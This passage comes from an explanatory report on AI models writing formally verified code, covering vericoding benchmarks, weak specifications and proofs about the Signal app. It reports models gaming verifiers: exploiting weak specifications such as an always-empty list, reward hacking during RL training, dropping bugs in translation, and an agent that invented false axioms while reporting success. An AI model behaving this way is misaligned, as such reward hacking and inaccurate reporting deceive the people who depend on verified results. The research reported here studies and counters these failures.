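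The specification still doesn't limit the length of an answer. For 3 + 1, the answers 0, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 both have the value 4, so a program that appended a million zeros to every answer would pass. The specification also doesn't limit running time. Programmers who write encryption software usually want running time not to depend on the secret digits, because an attacker might be able to measure it.

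The specification also doesn't require the program to add digit by digit. It could convert both lists to ordinary integers, add those, and convert the result back. This is a little harder in Dafny because `Value` is a ghost function, which a running program can't call, but a model could write its own version. In the Lean task, the function is an ordinary one that the program can call. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), one of the two theses, shows Claude Opus 4.7 trying this approach on a similar Lean task. Such a program would be correct, and a proof of it would be valid. But it would rely on software that can already add large numbers, which defeats the purpose if the goal was to write that software.

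### Valid proofs of the wrong thing

Bursuc and colleagues read five successful answers for each combination of language and source, or at most about 125 programs. Around 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations. So although every proof was valid, roughly one in four established something other than what the original problem intended.

In one Lean task, the program should sort a list and remove repeats, so that 5, 3, 5, 2 becomes 2, 3, 5. The specification requires the result to be in order, and requires that, for every number *x*:

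*x* is in the result if and only if *x* is in the input and occurs exactly once in the result

A model solved the task with a program that always returns an empty list. This passes because the condition mistakenly mentions the result on both sides. When the result is empty, the left side is false for every *x*. The right side is also false, because no number occurs once in an empty list, so the condition holds. Any selection of the input's numbers passes if it is in order and has no repeats. The file included an example with the right answer, but only as a comment, which Lean ignores.

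Other specifications were weak because a model had filled gaps in them. One Dafny specification used undefined functions for splitting text into lines and words. In the Verus translation, a model supplied definitions that return the word "dummy" for any text, and replaced the condition on valid inputs with `true`.

Models can also bypass the checker. Dafny and Verus let a programmer write `assume false`, which makes everything after it provable, and Lean accepts `sorry` in place of a proof. The screening script rejects both, and Bursuc and colleagues found no other cheating in the answers they read. They had expected a model to comment out the specification between two gaps by opening a comment in the first and closing it in the second, but no model did this.

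Weak specifications matter more once developers train a model to satisfy the checker. In the other MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) rewarded open-source models whenever Dafny accepted their answers. The success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had partly learned to find and exploit tasks with weak specifications. Tan then removed those tasks and let the models respond to error messages over several turns. In this second setup, the rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two results come from different sets of tasks, but the first clearly overstated what the models had learned.

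In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed their reward to prevent this. They count in advance how many facts a proof has to establish and give partial credit for each one, so a model can't raise its score by adding easy invariants such as `true`. A legitimate partial proof scores between 0 and 1, and a complete proof between 2 and 3. A program that verifies only because the model altered the specification scores at most 0, and one that assumes what it should prove scores at most −2. These penalties stop a model from changing the specification, but not from exploiting one that was already weak, as in the empty-list example.

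Training data may also have inflated the scores. The Python exercises, the NumPy documentation and much of DafnyBench were public before the newer models were trained, and some of the programs had proofs. A memorised proof is still valid, but a high score is then a weaker guide to how the model would do on a new problem. Bursuc and colleagues wrote the BigNum specifications from scratch, and the nine models together solved only 48.4% of them in Dafny. That result is consistent with inflated scores on the older problems, but it isn't strong evidence, because Bursuc and colleagues also chose the BigNum tasks to be hard.

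### Stating what someone wants

The people who wrote the sorting task's specification got it wrong even though the task's purpose was clear. Often the purpose is unclear. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user might want 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which drops every number that occurs more than once. A formal specification forces someone to choose, but a checker can't tell whether they chose what the user meant. Lahiri argues that only the user can judge that.

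Researchers can partially check a specification by taking a few inputs with known correct outputs, confirming that the specification accepts them, then altering the outputs and seeing whether it rejects them. Experts had given the label "strong" to a specification for finding the elements common to two lists. It required every number in the result to be in both lists, with no repeats. Altered outputs showed that it also accepted an empty result for any two lists, because it didn't require the result to include the common numbers. The fix was to replace "if" with "if and only if". The test depends on having good examples, so it can catch a weak specification but can't show that a specification is complete.

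Users can also help by answering simple questions. A system called TiCoder finds inputs for which a model's candidate programs give different outputs and asks the user which output is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written programs that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%.

The vericoding benchmark supplies the specification, so models don't have to write it. *VerifyThisBench* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 154 tasks from an annual contest for human verification experts, asking them to write the specification, program and proof from a description in English. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, passed 3.62% on its first attempt and 9.37% after five. Newer models would surely do better. A task counted as passed if the verification tool reported no errors, so these figures may include proofs of specifications that didn't match the description.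 Writing specifications was not the only difficulty, since no model passed more than 16% of a second set of tasks that came with parts of a human solution.

Lahiri (2026), in *Neuro-Formal Verification*, tested an AI agent on 103 correct and 103 buggy Python programs, each with a statement in Python of what it should do. The agent had to translate the program and the statement into Dafny, then prove that the program met the statement. Dafny accepted its proofs for 98% of the correct programs and also 98% of the buggy ones. The agent controlled the translation, and a translation that leaves out the bug is easy to verify.

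Lahiri's own method divides the work into stages, hides the goal from the agent during translation, and prevents the agent from changing the translation later. The method produced a verdict on 128 of the 206 programs, and 92% of those verdicts were right. Most errors came from input conditions that the agent had inferred wrongly from the documentation.

A reader could compare the Python and Dafny versions of the MIPS adder line by line. A large program would need a translator as trustworthy as the proof checker, and language models are not that trustworthy.

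### How far the scores rose in 2026

Yao tested newer models on 423 of the Lean tasks, from the three sources with the most reliable specifications. The nine models of 2025 had together solved about 31% of these. Yao first reran the original five-attempt loop with models that answered without reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%, only slightly more than the 22.5% GPT-5 had solved on the same tasks.

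Then Yao changed the set-up. The model could reason before answering, it kept the whole conversation instead of starting each attempt afresh, and it could search Lean's library of mathematics. A model call now meant either a search or an attempt at the proof. These were the results for four models:

| Model | 10 calls | 30 calls | 50 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 60.3% | 89.6% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 36.6% | 48.7% | 57.0% |
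| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.5% | 34.0% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.2% | 22.5% | 24.6% |

GPT-5.4 solved between a quarter and nearly all of the tasks, depending on how Yao ran it. The 27% score from 2025 probably understates what the models of that time could have done with better tools and more attempts. Ten calls to GPT-5.4 cost about 15 cents a task, so extra attempts are cheap. Yao considers the benchmark effectively saturated.

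GPT-5.4 solved 20 of the 62 BigNum tasks in its first 20 calls and another 22 in the next ten. Yao suggests that the model often stuck with its first approach for many calls before trying a better one. The late solutions are also some evidence against memorisation, since a model that remembered the answers would have produced them early. Memorisation was a concern because Bursuc and colleagues had published the benchmark and their results. However, the Lean files for BigNum have the lowest quality score in the benchmark, 18 out of 100. An automatic check found 49 definitions in them left unfinished with `sorry`, and a theorem that relies on an unfinished definition may guarantee less than it appears to.

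Results on harder proofs are lower. *VerusWeave* (Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) uses proofs from four open-source Verus projects, including a memory allocator. The programs run several threads at once, which can interfere with each other in ways that tests rarely reveal. AI agents had 20 minutes to restore the missing parts of a proof without changing the code or specification. Using GPT-5.6 Luna, four agents restored 75% to 85% of single gaps, but only 29% to 47% of whole modules, where they had to fill many gaps that depend on each other. Ribeiro and colleagues blocked web searches, but they say the models may have seen the original proofs in training, so the rates on new code could be lower.

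Tan reports weak early results on another large benchmark, which comes from a project to verify a cryptographic library that Signal uses.

Ma and colleagues report much higher scores on long specifications. Their second benchmark, SWE-Proof, uses real problems reported in widely used Python projects. A typical specification has 117 lines, compared with 16 in DafnyBench. After training against the verifier, their models wrote verified code for every task in a held-out set, up from 56.3% before training. But the proofs cover a separate Python program that models the required behaviour. When the agent also had to fix the project itself, its fix passed the project's own tests for 72.5% of the held-out problems. The gap between the two figures reflects faults in the project's code that a proof about the model can miss.

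### AI proofs in mathematics

Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 prediction about AI finding proofs is easiest to test in mathematics, because researchers have built large collections of theorems for machines to prove.

The prediction has held up well. On miniF2F, a set of competition problems, the best systems proved about 50% in mid-2024, and ByteDance's Seed-Prover reached 99.6% a year later. On PutnamBench, which uses problems from a difficult American university competition, scores rose from just over 50% in August 2025 to nearly 88% with the next version of Seed-Prover. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof performed at silver-medal level in 2024, and Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, reached gold-medal level in 2025. Tan also credits Aristotle with Lean proofs of several previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

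These systems also search through many candidates and divide hard goals into smaller ones, as Tegmark and Omohundro recommended. Goedel-Prover tried up to 25,600 candidates on its hardest problems, and Harmonic used half a million processors to run Lean for its Olympiad entry. The first vericoding tests in Lean used only five attempts per task, which helps explain why their scores were so far below those in mathematics.

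Competition math problems come with precise statements, whereas a person asking for a program often doesn't know exactly what they mean. Even a precise statement can be slow to translate into Lean. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to check a modern theorem by the mathematician Peter Scholze, a team of experts took a month just to state the main intermediate result formally.

### Writing programs and extracting them

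The benchmarks show that a model can meet a specification someone gives it, mostly for short functions. Bursuc and colleagues say a solution typically takes fewer than 100 lines. Finding the proof was the main obstacle when people verified such functions by hand, and that obstacle has largely gone.

This helps with the last step of the extraction plan, proving that the extracted program is correct. It also makes errors in the program easier to find, because a failed proof shows the researcher where to look.

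The benchmarks don't test whether anyone can extract what a network has learned. Their tasks are ones programmers already know how to do, such as sorting a list or adding two numbers, and a model can solve them with algorithms from its training data. A model that scored 100% on all of these benchmarks might still be unable to write a program that captures its own skill at translating French.

A test of extraction would have to start from a trained network, as in the sorting experiment that Tegmark and Omohundro proposed. Adding a proof that the extracted program always agrees with the network would connect that experiment to vericoding. Neither DafnyBench nor the vericoding benchmark includes such a task.

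## Verifying the code of the Signal messaging app

In his November 2025 talk, Tegmark said that verifying Signal would produce "the first ever formally verified messaging app". Signal is a good choice because its developers publish both the code and a description of how the encryption should work. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, Signal protects the messages of more than 100 million people. A year after the talk, nobody has verified the whole app, but several groups have verified important parts of it.

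### What there is to prove

When someone first writes to a new contact, a procedure called PQXDH gives both people a shared secret. It works even if the contact is offline, because the contact's phone has already left the necessary keys on a server. The Double Ratchet then derives a new key for every message. A thief who steals the current key can't work out earlier ones, a property called forward secrecy. The phones also keep exchanging fresh secrets, so a thief who copies the keys once and then loses access will soon be unable to read new messages, which is called post-compromise security. The newer Triple Ratchet adds a component called SPQR to protect messages against future quantum computers.

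Even if the design of Signal's protocol is sound, the code could depart from it or get the arithmetic wrong, so a full verification needs proofs at several levels. In April 2026, the Beneficial AI Foundation, Signal and the Lean FRO announced Signal Shot, which the Lean FRO (2026) describes as a public moonshot to verify the protocol and its Rust code in Lean.

Slides that Tegmark presented that month divide the work into stages. Contributors first prove that the abstract protocols are secure against a modelled attacker and, separately, that individual Rust functions are correct. They then connect the two, so that the security theorems apply to the code. The last stage covers session management and how the protocols behave together. In April the project was still on the first stage, and the slides included a request for help with specifications and proofs for SPQR and for libsignal, Signal's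 main library.

### A theorem about large numbers

Verification is furthest along for curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for the elliptic-curve arithmetic behind Signal's keys. The library calculates with whole numbers modulo *p* = 2^255 − 19. These are too large for a chip to handle whole, so the code splits each number into five parts, each with a place value 2^51 times that of the one before. Additions make the parts grow, and a short function reduces them again.

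The method also works with two decimal digits and a modulus of 97. For example, 25 tens and 14 units make 264. The method keeps 5 tens and 4 units and carries 1 ten and 2 hundreds. The carried ten brings the tens to 6. Because 100 is 97 + 3, each hundred can be replaced by 3 units, which brings the units to 10. The result is 70, the remainder when 264 is divided by 97. The Rust function similarly multiplies any overflow from the top part by 19 and adds it to the bottom part.

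For any input of five 64-bit numbers, the theorem in Tegmark's slides guarantees that the output equals the input modulo *p*, and that the output as a whole and each of its five parts stay below set limits. The theorem needs both the equality and the limits, because a function that returned its input unchanged would satisfy the equality, and one that always returned zero would satisfy the limits. There are about 2 × 10^96 possible inputs, far too many to test.

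### Who writes the proofs

As in vericoding, people write the specifications and AI agents can write the proofs, but here the code already exists. According to the slides, people also review the finished proofs for clarity and speed. The slides give no figure for the share of proofs that agents wrote.

The Beneficial AI Foundation has worked on the dalek library in both Verus and Lean. At one point, the dashboard for the Verus project, *Formally Verifying Dalek Elliptic Curve Cryptography*, listed 607 functions, of which 84 had specifications and 43 of those were proved. The developers have since finished a proof of the library. It took three people five months of focused work, according to Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*.

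Sun and colleagues then had an AI system prove the library again. They gave it the code, the specifications of its public functions, and a trusted collection of definitions and arithmetic facts, all of which stayed fixed. The system, built on Claude Fable 5, wrote the rest of the proof in 11.4 hours for $467 in fees, and Verus accepted the result. This is a large saving, but some of the five months may have gone into material that the system was given at the start.

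An earlier version of the system had reported success on 97.1% of the proofs. An audit found that 11 of them relied on axioms the agent had invented, ten of which were false for some inputs. Another five broke proofs elsewhere in the library. The agent's instructions prohibited both, but no program enforced those instructions. A program enforced only the rule against changing the specification, which held for all 451 rounds. Sun and colleagues therefore added automatic checks for the other rules, including one that stops the agent from copying the original proof out of the project's version history.

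The false axioms had passed Verus without an error, and Sun and colleagues found them only because they audited the whole library.

The dalek library is also the source of Dalek-Bench, a Lean benchmark. Tan built a system that splits a goal into smaller ones and repairs failed proofs using Lean's error messages. It raised the success rate on a pilot set of vericoding tasks from 46.2% to 69.2%, but its early results on Dalek-Bench were weak, and Tan concluded that it needs better ways to judge its progress and choose its tools. Three months later, Sun and colleagues did far better on the same library, but they used Verus, so their result doesn't show how well AI could now do in Lean.

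### A proof about the compiled program

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a much larger result. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) reports proofs that libsignal's PQXDH handshake and Triple Ratchet provide forward secrecy, authentication, post-compromise security and handshake secrecy. The proofs apply to the compiled program, the instructions that an Arm processor runs.

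The researchers and their agents first described in Lean what each instruction does to the processor's memory and registers. They drafted specifications of Signal's security, and human experts reviewed every one. Agents then wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. About 1.2 million cover the reasoning behind the protocol and 5.3 million cover the instructions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. Readers have to trust Lean's checker and about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description.

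The researchers tested the specifications by putting two long-fixed bugs back into the code. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. This is better evidence than a failed search for a proof of security would have been. But two known bugs are a small test of whether the specifications would exclude unknown ones.

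The proof covers a small test program, called a harness, that uses libsignal for one-to-one sessions and messages. It does not cover the whole library, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out. The real app might call the library in ways that the harness never does. For example, an app that restored an old copy of a session might use a key twice. The researchers also assumed that the low-level cryptographic components meet their specifications. The dalek proofs concern such components and might remove some of those assumptions, but someone would have to show that the two sets of specifications match.

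### The cost compared with seL4

Before AI could write proofs, the best-known example of verified system software was the seL4 kernel. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu et al., 2026) estimates the effort at roughly twenty person-years. In 2009, seL4's developers reported about 8,700 lines of C and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. They spent nearly half of the twenty person-years on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse.

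| Project | Size of the proof | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, mostly by hand | 200,000 lines | About 20 person-years |
| Dalek library, original proof | 1,178 proof obligations | Three people for five months (1.25 person-years) |
| Dalek library, by AI from fixed contracts | 2,031 checks in Verus | 11.4 hours and $467, plus the work on the contracts |
| Part of libsignal, by DeepMind | 6.5 million lines | Four weeks |

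The line counts are a poor measure of difficulty because the projects proved different things and AI-written proofs can be much longer than necessary. DeepMind's paper has nine authors, who would have put in about 0.7 person-years if all had worked full time for the four weeks. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind verifies part of Signal protocol*, the company has not disclosed the project's cost, and earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation helped speed it up. Even so, the saving in expert labour is probably very large.

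Most of the remaining work went into specifications. Chaudhuri and colleagues concluded that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", and Lim and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion.

### Would Signal be the first?

Tegmark's claim was about a whole app and may still come true, but verified messaging code predates it. In 2019, researchers published a new implementation of the Signal protocol with proofs in F\*, another verification language. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) also cites EverCrypt, a library of verified cryptographic code written in F\*. Cryspen, a verification company, helped Signal with its post-quantum upgrade and described that work in October 2025, a month before Tegmark's talk. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* reports proofs about Rust code that use Lean and Aeneas, the translator that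 Signal Shot also uses.

DeepMind's paper makes the narrower claim that its proofs are the first to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. The 2019 work doesn't contradict this, because its developers wrote new code instead of verifying the code that Signal's users run. DeepMind reached its result before Signal Shot had announced a comparable one, so if Signal becomes the first verified messaging app, much of the credit may belong to other groups.

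### What people must still trust

The three kinds of proof rely on different things:

| Trusted part | Verus proof of dalek | Lean proof of translated Rust | DeepMind's proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Translation from Rust to Lean | Not used | Yes (Aeneas) | Not used |
| Rust compiler | Yes | Yes | No |
| Description of the processor | Not used | Not used | Yes |
| Proof checker | Verus and the Z3 solver | Lean's kernel | Lean's kernel |
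| Hardware | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Verifying compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler, which could introduce a bug even if the source code was proved correct. But it requires trusting a description of the processor, and the theorem covers only one compiled version. DeepMind verified a version for Linux on Arm, which is not the program that people install on an iPhone.

Lean's kernel is the easiest of these parts to check. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

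All three approaches also depend on mathematical assumptions, such as that nobody can quickly solve the problem underlying elliptic-curve cryptography. The foundation's dashboard excludes attacks that measure a calculation's running time or power use.

The proofs don't cover users' devices either. A tampered version of the app could copy messages before encrypting them, and spyware on a phone could read them off the screen. Users can also expose messages by mistake. In March 2025, US officials accidentally added a journalist to a Signal group where they discussed air strikes, and he received their messages even though Signal's encryption worked as designed.

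### What a verified Signal would show about AI

The case for verifying infrastructure has grown stronger as AI has improved at finding bugs. Tan cites Anthropic's claim that its Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Developers who rely on testing and patching have to fix such bugs before attackers using a similar model exploit them. If a proof is sound and its assumptions hold, the code has no bugs of the kind the proof rules out for any attacker to find. Success with Signal would show that this protection is practical for software people already use.

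Attackers would then look for weaknesses the proofs don't cover. In March 2026, according to Tan, attackers slipped malicious code into LiteLLM, a tool that connects company software to AI models, and the AI coding assistants of several companies installed it automatically. Verified encryption would not have helped those companies. Signal is also an unusually favourable case, because cryptographers have spent decades working out what a secure messaging protocol should guarantee. DeepMind's researchers hope to move on to medical devices and power grids, where engineers may have to define many of the guarantees from scratch. Chaudhuri told Wired that there is "a long distance to go" before the method covers all software, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption*.

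Verifying Signal's code doesn't involve extracting knowledge from a neural network. People designed Signal's protocol and divided its code into functions with known purposes, so each function can have a specification. The same methods could verify the software that runs a language model. One could prove that the software multiplies the model's weights correctly on every input, much as the dalek theorem shows that the library handles large numbers correctly. But the proof would hold equally for a model that helps its users and one that deceives them, because the two would differ only in their weights.
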